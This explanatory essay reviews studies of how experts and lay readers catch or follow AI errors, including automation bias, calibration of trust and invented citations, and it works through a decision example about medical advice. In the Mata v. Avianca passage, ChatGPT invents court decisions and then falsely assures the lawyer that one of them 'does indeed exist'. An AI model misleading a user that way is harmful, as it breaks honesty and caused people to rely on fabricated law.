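The NASA scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study were as well prepared as possible to spot errors, because they were reading about papers they had written. All ten found wrong and incomplete answers without prompting. But only one made a point of checking the references, even though the model often invented authors, journals and page numbers. Another noticed a false reference only because it got the scientist's own name wrong.

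The researchers then gave the scientists a list of 34 questions, some of them about references. In the paper's table, eight scientists now found invented details in the references, although the text names only five. To find these errors, they had to think of looking, but they didn't need to know more about their field. A novice can check whether an article exists as quickly as a professor can. The scientists found the list tiring, so few people would use it for every answer.

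Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured more precisely how often people with professional experience catch a machine's errors. Twelve people with teaching experience watched twelve teaching videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and use of examples. They then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points and counted 26 of these as valid planted errors. They had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered its ratings.

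The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the ratings that the AI had got about right. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. The planted errors should have been fairly easy to find, because the researchers had left out any that required knowledge from outside the video to spot.

The raters seldom changed their ratings, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Some of this was reasonable, since someone who has already given a good rating should keep it when the AI's is wrong. Keeping a rating did more harm when the AI was right and the rater wasn't. Even so, the raters' average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered ratings. One researcher had set the reference ratings after reading the AI's comments, which probably biased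 them in the AI's favor. With references based only on the raters' first opinions, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

The AI caught one mistake that all twelve raters missed. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in the first stage of division, but it happens before division begins. A skilled teacher can be a novice in the subject of a lesson, and one rater commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Dong and colleagues found 16 ratings in which the AI may have noticed something the raters overlooked, but they treat this number as an upper limit because some may be differences of opinion.

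Experts can be misled in their own field too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
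| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against the evidence is called automation bias. Experience helped, since the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but even they misclassified more than half of those X-rays. The 27 participants were split into three groups, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

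Dong and colleagues' raters may have resisted the AI better because they recorded their own opinions before seeing its ratings, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they were deciding. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Still, the patient loses nothing by asking the pharmacist for her advice before showing her the chatbot's answer. The patient might also wait to say where the answer came from until the pharmacist has commented on it, because the doctors in Shekar and colleagues' study seem to have rated answers lower when they knew a machine had written them.

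### Why these percentages can't be ranked

Dong and colleagues' raters, who were teachers judging lessons, caught 44% of the errors, and Kabir and colleagues' programmers caught about 61%. The lay readers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey rejected the bad health advice 58% of the time on average. The lay readers probably scored higher than the teachers because their task was easier. Some of the health advice was absurd, while many of the altered ratings the teachers checked were only two points off on a scale where even the raters disagreed with one another.

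A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because someone who calls every answer wrong catches every error. Dong and colleagues reported both rates, but we can't tell how many correct statements the programmers doubted from the fact that they overlooked 39% of errors. The studies also differed in how much time people had, whether they could look things up and whether anyone had warned them to expect mistakes. Comparisons within one study, such as the one between more and less experienced radiologists, are much safer.

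### How much knowledge would be enough?

Researchers could repeat the previous section's experiment with people at every level, from complete novices through medical students and general practitioners to specialists in blood clotting. They would also test everyone's knowledge and plot catch rates and false alarms against the scores.

That alone wouldn't show that knowledge was the cause, because specialists also tend to be older, more careful and more used to reading medical prose. So the researchers should also randomly assign novices to get an hour's lesson on blood thinners, an hour's lesson on how chatbots go wrong, both lessons or neither. If the lesson on blood thinners closed most of the gap with the doctors, the patient could learn enough in an evening. If the lesson on chatbots worked nearly as well, she could use it for other subjects too.

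Even complete results wouldn't identify a level of knowledge that is always enough, because the level needed depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a reviewer objects to 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as Dong and colleagues' raters did (a pharmacist's rates could be very different). An objection is 4.4 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, an objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 52%. If the reviewer doesn't object, the chance falls only to 13%.

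If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the same objection leaves only a 19% chance that the answer is wrong. The objection would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to make the answer more likely wrong than right. A reviewer who objects to one right answer in ten can't reach that, because their ratio would be only 10 even if they caught every mistake. As chatbots improve, reviewers have to get better at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones. The patient could still act on a weaker objection if doing so takes little effort. A 19% chance of a serious mistake is a good reason to ring the pharmacist, even if the objection came from her nephew.

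## Do non-experts overestimate machines?

The patient will ring the pharmacist only if she thinks the chatbot might be wrong. If novices generally expect too much of machines, many will skip that call when they most need it.

Studies of trust in machines measure at least three things. Some researchers ask people how credible or competent a source seems. Others record how far people move towards its advice. A few compare people's confidence in the answers with the share that are right, and only this comparison can show that people overestimate a machine. We can't tell whether a trust rating of 4 out of 5 is too high or too low until someone checks the answers. Following a machine's advice doesn't show overestimation either, because it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right.

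Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the patient gives each of its answers an 85% chance of being right (invented figures). She slightly underestimates the chatbot, yet she will probably follow all of its wrong answers. If a pharmacist would have answered those questions correctly, the patient relies on the chatbot too much even though she doesn't overestimate its accuracy.

### From ELIZA to algorithm appreciation

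In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It followed simple rules, often turning what the user had typed into a question. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Users overestimated how much ELIZA understood, but they couldn't overestimate the accuracy of its factual answers because it gave none.

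In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in pilots and other people who worked with automated aids. They distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong suggestion, as the radiologists in the previous section did. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. The patient would make an error of omission if she never thought about her kidneys because the chatbot hadn't mentioned them.

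Later findings seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

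Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person, in tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

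Both findings can be true, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People may start with high expectations of a machine and abandon them quickly after a mistake. The preference for algorithms in Logg and colleagues' experiments also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reviews this research and cites evidence that aversion to algorithms is stronger when a task seems subjective, and that people rely on an algorithm more if they can adjust its advice slightly.

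The patient is more like Logg's lay participants. She may never find out which of a chatbot's earlier answers were wrong, so she has had little reason to lower her expectations.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

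In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random selection of questions and confidently defend the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, a likelihood ratio close to the 1.1 for Shekar and colleagues' lay readers.

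The table shows the percentage of questions people got right, including those on which they didn't consult the chatbot.

| | Worked alone | Chatbot gave right answers | Chatbot gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot improved accuracy overall. If it was right half the time, people in the first experiment who could use it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. A chatbot this unreliable could still help because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. For the same reason, the 80% figure overstates how many people it misled.

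People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, with an average rating of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for the others, so the chatbot added only about 6 points of overconfidence. This figure is rough because each person gave a single rating for the whole test and may not have meant it as a probability.

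Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they count every wrong AI answer a person followed as a case of it. But that count would include someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still found the wrong answer, 10 cents, convincing. The experiments therefore show that people missed the errors, but they don't establish that people failed to look for them.

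In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit (72% and 75%).

In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so this wasn't simply algorithm aversion, in which people turn against a machine after seeing it fail. The likelihood ratio of accepting an answer was about 1.6 for them and 1.1 for the others.

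However, the bonus and feedback improved people's unaided reasoning even more. When the chatbot was wrong, these participants scored about 19 points lower than they did alone, compared with 12 points lower for the others. Each person answered only one question unaided, so the difference between these gaps may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made a wrong answer less damaging. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so we can't tell which made people more selective. The patient has plenty of motivation to get the right answer, but she won't get feedback before she has to decide about tomorrow's tablet.

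### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to suspend judgement, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

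Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would get almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment (1a), people who wanted advice could query the model live. The later experiments used its recorded wrong answers, and in the last one people saw these without asking for them. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

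| Experiment | Suspended judgement: without AI, with AI | Answered correctly: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36%, 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 44%, 3% | Not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
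| 4, money at stake | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

When AI advice was available, hardly anyone declined to answer. The share of correct answers also fell, so some people must have missed questions they would have got right without the advice.

Experiment 2 also measured confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence rose from about 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People were therefore overconfident by about 2 points without AI and about 66 points with it, so they overestimated the machine on these questions.

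Under the payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. At the rates in the table, the average participant in experiment 2 would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people without AI suspend judgement more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no clear sign that it did in any of the three experiments that tested this.

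People may have wrongly believed that the AI's advice had taught them enough to reply, without changing how much they felt they needed to know. This is a simpler explanation than the suggestion that a fluent answer lowers that threshold. A lower threshold should have made people less confident in their answers than before, but they were much more confident. Telling people that it's fine to say "I don't know" could raise a threshold that is too low, but it would do little for those who feel sure, who need evidence about how often the AI is wrong.

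### How fair were these tests?

Critics can object that both teams made the AI wrong far more often than it usually is. People who had found chatbots reliable had good reason to follow its answers, and nobody warned them that the questions were unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues never told participants which model they were using. They also tested three leading models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A participant who was used to such models could reasonably have been 76% confident.

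So even the gap between confidence and accuracy can mislead, as it could with the unusually hard questions that Steyvers and colleagues chose.

Shaw and Nave's figures give a rough idea of what would happen with a better chatbot. Suppose people treated its answers in the same way however reliable it was. If it gave the right answer to a share r of the questions, then:

share people get right = 31.5% + 39.5% × r

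They would do better with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get 67% of the questions right instead of 46%.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be the best policy where the AI is more accurate than people. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) repeats this point for structured, well-defined tasks. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave said that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He worries that when the AI is wrong, people end up worse off than they would have been alone. He wants a system that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong".

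That is a very demanding standard. Unless users can tell which answers are wrong, any adviser they follow, even a good doctor, will sometimes harm them.

Marcoccia and colleagues defend their design differently. They deliberately used bad advice because researchers can't easily tell careless deference from sensible delegation when advice is good. They weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI usually is, and they say it is untested whether people would be just as likely to stop suspending judgement if the advice were usually right. This is a good defence of the experiments as a test of how wrong advice affects people, but it doesn't show that people expect too much of chatbots in general.

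Shaw and Nave's third experiment is harder to dismiss. Its participants could see from the feedback that the chatbot often misled them, yet they accepted 58% of its wrong answers. But they answered only seven questions, so they had little chance to work out how unreliable it was.

### Advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

However, people often express less trust in AI than in human experts. In a 2024 study by Moritz Reis and colleagues, people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI had been involved in writing it. As described earlier, many people would also rather see a human therapist than a chatbot, even after rating the chatbot's answers more highly.

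*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested several labels for the source of advice on 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Each person read three conversations in which someone asked for health advice. One group believed the advice came from a licensed nurse, another from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third from ChatGPT.

Two of the conversations also varied whether the advice sounded right. In the one about chest discomfort, some participants read advice to seek emergency care at once, while others read advice to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Landrum and colleagues wrote both versions to be accurate.

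People found the advice more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse than from either AI source. But how intuitive the advice sounded mattered about as much as its source and sometimes more, especially in the chest pain case. People rated accurate advice lower because it surprised them. The patient could easily make the same mistake, since staying on a blood thinner before having a tooth out may sound reckless whoever recommends it.

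People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. A general campaign against trusting machines might therefore miss the people most inclined to replace a doctor with a machine.

The nurse's higher ratings don't show that people underestimate AI, because nurses may really give better advice. Participants also had to identify the source correctly to stay in the study, so they may have paid more attention to the label than an ordinary reader would.

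The ratings also don't contradict the experiments in which people followed wrong answers, because someone can prefer a nurse to a chatbot and still prefer the chatbot to her own guess. Landrum and colleagues compared the AI with a licensed professional, while Shaw and Nave's participants had only their own reasoning as an alternative.

### How much weight people give to ChatGPT, students and linguists

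Fu and Hanaki compared these alternatives in a series of experiments at the University of Osaka. Students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a person had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. The students then saw someone else's estimate and could change their own. Fu and Hanaki measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

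The weight given to advice is 0 if a student ignores it and 1 if they adopt it completely. A student who first said 40%, received advice of 80% and settled on 60% gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

| Source of advice | When | Average weight | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 72.1% |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 71.9% |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 69.2% |
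| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 72.2% |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 71.6% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average distance from the true percentage. Always answering 50% would have scored about 60%.

The students gave ChatGPT far more weight than they gave one another. Fu and Hanaki emphasise that its advice was better, but the average difference in the main experiment was only 0.2 points. The students' own first estimates were about as accurate, at around 71%. When two estimates are equally good, it is best to roughly average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students used ChatGPT's advice fairly sensibly. Their bigger mistake was to give too little weight to other students. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser, which matches the weights of 0.32 and 0.33 here.

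In 2025 the students who received advice gave the most weight to the linguists' advice, although it was slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's. Fu and Hanaki avoid comparing the two because the eleven linguists, unlike the students, weren't paid for accuracy. But the students who received the advice didn't know that. If they overestimated either source in these sessions, they overestimated the human experts at least as much as the machine.

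These results may not extend far beyond this task. Just over half of the students in the main experiment were studying engineering, and people may expect a machine to be good at recognising machine-written text. The patient may well give a chatbot less weight than these results suggest when it contradicts her own doctor.

### People who know little about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it, based on data from several countries and six further studies. It also reports that people expected those who understand AI to be keener to use it.

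Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program writes a poem may feel awe when it does, because the task seems to require human qualities. The link between low knowledge and receptivity was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities. People's differing views of AI's capability did not explain the link.

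The study provides little evidence that people who know less about AI overestimate its accuracy, because a person can enjoy using something that feels magical without expecting it to be right. Shaw and Nave's results are more relevant, since participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI, not knowledge of it.

Learning how chatbots go wrong might make novices more cautious, even though it doesn't teach them the subject they are asking about. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest testing whether it would also make people more willing to say "I don't know". If it made them reject right and wrong answers equally often, they would be more cautious but no better at choosing which answers to trust.

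### When people expect too little

People have often underestimated what machines could do. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, predicted that he would beat DeepMind's AlphaGo program 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. Nave used Go as an example on The Capitol Forum's call, after the host argued that AI was of little use for most work requiring judgement.

Forecasters have also underestimated machines. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best model reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, generalists with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI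 and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In this case, the non-specialists underestimated machines even more than the specialists did.

Predicting what next year's models will be able to do is different from judging an answer on a screen, and the same person could get both wrong. She might doubt that a machine could ever give medical advice, then accept a particular piece of advice because it reads well. Dreyfuss and Raux's work suggests that people can also underestimate AI on hard problems and overestimate it on easy ones if they assume it struggles with whatever is hard for humans.

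Opinions of AI also go out of date. A participant who learned afterwards that Step 3.5 Flash had got nearly every film question wrong might conclude that chatbots can't answer such questions, but stronger models can already answer most of them. The patient could make the same mistake if she last tried a chatbot in 2023 and caught it inventing a fact.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy directly

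The experiment proposed earlier, in which novices estimate the probability that a current chatbot's answer is right, could also show whether they overestimate machines. The researchers would have to use a fair sample of ordinary questions, not specially hard ones, and include a human expert's answers as well. For each source, they would then calculate:

overestimation = average stated probability − share of answers that are right

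Testing whether novices overestimate machines requires a comparison with a human expert. If novices overestimated a chatbot's reliability by 10 points and a doctor's by 12, they would be too trusting of advice in general, not of machines in particular. Some readers would see answers labeled with the wrong source, to separate the effect of the source's name from the effect of its writing.

Another group would use chatbots that were right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, with and without feedback, and could suspend judgement instead of answering. If people did so equally rarely with all three, even after plenty of feedback, Marcoccia and colleagues' concern would apply well beyond unusual questions about films. If they became more cautious only with the worst chatbot, following an ordinary one would look much more sensible.

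Researchers would have to repeat the study as models changed. Suppose people are 80% confident in a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, and their confidence stays the same when a new version is right 90% of the time. They would go from overestimating the chatbot by 10 points to underestimating it by 10.

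## Weighing an expert against an AI: a worked example

The patient still has to decide whether to take tomorrow's tablet. Her doctor's answer is to stop and the chatbot's is to continue, so exactly one of them is right. Suppose she knows that the doctor answers 85% of questions like hers correctly and the chatbot 92%. (The accuracy rates, costs and harms in this example are illustrative.) Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the chatbot is no more likely to be wrong on a question the doctor gets wrong than on any other.

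### When the two sources disagree or agree

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance of each possible outcome:

- both right: 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782
- only the chatbot right: 0.15 × 0.92 = 0.138
- only the doctor right: 0.85 × 0.08 = 0.068
- both wrong: 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012

On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever only one of them is right. The chance that the chatbot is the one that is right is therefore:

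0.138 ÷ (0.138 + 0.068) = 67%

If they had given the same answer, the chance that it was right would have been:

0.782 ÷ (0.782 + 0.012) = 98%

The 92% may be too high, because it could come from tests that gave the chatbot complete descriptions. Bean and colleagues found that patients often leave out facts that matter. Suppose the chatbot is right only 75% of the time on questions as patients phrase them. Then the chatbot alone is right on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% of questions, and the doctor alone is right on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25%. When they disagree, the chatbot's chance of being right falls to 11.25 ÷ 32.5, or about 35%, so the patient would do better to follow the doctor. The two would be equally good guides if the chatbot's accuracy were 85%, the same as the doctor's.

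Now suppose the chatbot is again right 92% of the time, but its errors are no longer independent of the doctor's. AI models share errors with one another, and a doctor and a chatbot could too if, for example, both learned from the same outdated guideline. Suppose both are wrong on the same 5% of questions. The chatbot is wrong on 8% in total, so it alone is wrong on 3%. The doctor is wrong on 15%, so he alone is wrong on 10%. Both are right on the remaining 82%. An answer they agree on is now right 82 ÷ 87, or 94%, of the time. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 10 ÷ 13, or 77%, of the time.

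| Out of 10,000 questions | Both right | Only chatbot right | Only doctor right | Both wrong | Chatbot right if they disagree | Answer right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 7,820 | 1,380 | 680 | 120 | 67% | 98% |
| Chatbot right 75% of the time | 6,375 | 1,125 | 2,125 | 375 | 35% | 94% |
| Both wrong 5% of the time | 8,200 | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 77% | 94% |

When the expert and the chatbot share some errors, they disagree less often (on 13% of questions instead of 20.6%). The gap between their track records is still 7 points, so the chatbot is right in a larger share of their disagreements.

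The 67% also assumes that, before anyone answered, stopping and continuing were equally likely to be right. Suppose the patient learns that continuing is right for 80% of people having a tooth out, and that each source is equally accurate whichever answer is right. The odds in favour of continuing then start at 4:1, and the disagreement multiplies them by 0.138 ÷ 0.068, or about 2, to give roughly 8:1, or 89%. If continuing were right for only 20% of such people, the same disagreement would leave the chatbot with a 34% chance of being right. What is usual for patients like her can therefore matter as much as the difference between the two sources.

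### How sure she needs to be

Whether 67% is enough depends on what she would lose by being wrong. Let G be what she gains, compared with waiting, if she acts on an answer that turns out to be right. Let L be what she loses, compared with waiting, if it turns out to be wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, acting beats waiting when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

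p > L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose the chatbot also suggests asking for a morning appointment, so that the clinic will still be open if her gum bleeds afterwards. Following this advice is worth £30 to her if it is good, but loses her £10 worth of convenience if it is pointless. The threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, so she could sensibly follow the advice even if it was more likely to be wrong than right.

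The decision about her tablets is more dangerous. Following the chatbot without ringing the pharmacist first saves her only one phone call. Suppose that a wrong answer leads to a serious bleed or clot in one case in 500, and that she would make 9,500 phone calls to avoid that harm. On average, a wrong answer is then as bad for her as making 9,500 ÷ 500, or 19, phone calls. The threshold for following the chatbot is therefore 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%.

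She should ring at 67% or even 77%. If the doctor and the chatbot had agreed, she could have skipped the call at 98% but not at 94%, so shared errors could change what she should do. Ringing first means suspending judgement, which people in the film experiments seldom did once they had an AI's answer.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) mentions the real case of a man who was hospitalised with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following ChatGPT's advice on cutting down on salt. He would have been wise to ask a pharmacist first, and the delay would have done almost no harm, since few people need to change their diet the same day.

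If she can't reach anyone before the extraction, she has to compare the harm each mistake would do. Suppose wrongly stopping the tablets would do three times as much harm, on average, as wrongly continuing them. The same formula gives a threshold for continuing of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so she should continue even if the chatbot's chance of being right is only 35%. If wrongly continuing did three times as much harm as wrongly stopping, the threshold would be 75%, and she should stop even though the chatbot is probably right. She can't estimate these harms herself, so one of the most useful things she can ask her doctor is how bad each mistake would be.

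### Opening the source that an answer cites

The patient can also look for evidence about this particular answer. If the chatbot cites guidance from a professional body, she can open it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel describes how two New York lawyers cited cases they hadn't read, several of which ChatGPT had made up.

Roberto Mata was suing an airline because a metal serving cart had hit his knee. The airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts, had to research an unfamiliar question about bankruptcy and an international treaty. He used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue Mata's side, then to provide supporting cases, and then for more. It produced six court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document after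 checking its style but none of its citations.

Schwartz did carry out some checks. He found two of ChatGPT's other cases in a legal database, which may have reassured him. He also searched for the full text of one invented decision, *Varghese*, but when he couldn't find it, he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". That reply was nearly worthless as evidence because it came from the same system that had invented the case. The failed search was much better evidence that the case might not exist.

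A reader with no legal training could have found some of the problems. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death, turns into a different man's claim that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight, and then stops without a conclusion. But it names real judges and has a plausible case number, so it would have looked like an ordinary court decision to someone who only glanced at it.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving such invented material by 23 November 2026. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, though some of it may disappear as he adds decisions to the recent quarters. He doesn't think the total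 is large, all things considered.

The total can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and doesn't track all false citations. Experts make this mistake as well as novices. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

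Newer models seem to invent far fewer references. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invented references, though some still did. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out that Queen and Zou's analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

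This is good news, but it makes checking that a reference exists less useful. If nearly every reference is genuine, whether the answer is right or wrong, finding that one exists has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The patient also has to read the cited passage. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 AI errors in court documents. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. Someone who only checked that each case existed could have missed nearly half of the errors.

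Published research also contains invented references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 references whose titles didn't appear in any of four large databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. The fake references looked genuine because they suited the papers' subjects and named real researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates a much larger total, 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, but its audit also covered collections of unpublished papers. The true number is uncertain, though both audits found a sharp rise.

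Even on the higher estimate, a given reference is very likely to be real. If the patient opens the guidance, she can see whether it covers her drug and a single extraction, but she can't tell whether it is out of date, whether its authors read the research correctly, or whether the chatbot left out a better source that contradicts it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 is right with one multiplication. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm any "yes" answer when given a short proof. No one has yet proved whether computers could also solve all of these problems quickly.

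Many everyday answers take longer to find than to check. If a chatbot finds the rule about pets in a 90-page lease and gives the page number, the tenant can check the rule in a minute. Schwartz's question was partly of this kind. Finding a decision that supports an argument can take days, but he could have looked up each citation on free websites he knew of.

A claim that something doesn't exist is usually much harder to check. If the chatbot's answer is that the lease has no rule about pets, the tenant has to read all 90 pages to confirm it. Likewise, the patient can't confirm from any single page that none of her medicines interact, though one warning in an official leaflet could disprove it. Predictions and overall judgements are harder still. What happens to this patient won't show whether two days without tablets raises the risk of a clot, because that risk is an average over thousands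 of patients.

The patient can sometimes replace a question she can't check with one she can. For example, she can't verify that continuing is safe, but she could ask for the exact passage that gives the rule for her drug and for one tooth, and read it. This would show whether the chatbot reported the rule correctly, though not whether the rule is a good one.

### Asking again in a fresh session

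If the patient repeats her question in the same conversation, the chatbot's first answer influences its second. She should ask again in a new session and give the same facts in a different order, in case the first answer depended on their order. If the answer changes, either the model is uncertain or her wording affected it, and both are good reasons to ring the pharmacist.

A repeated answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. Given the disagreement, the chatbot has a 67% chance of being right. Under the invented rates from the first section, a repeated answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises that chance to 80%, while a changed answer has a ratio of about 0.18 and lowers it to 27%. With the ratio of about 1.2 that the largest GPT-4.1 model had on hard science questions, a repeated answer raises the chance only to 71%. None of these figures reaches the 95% she needs to skip the call.

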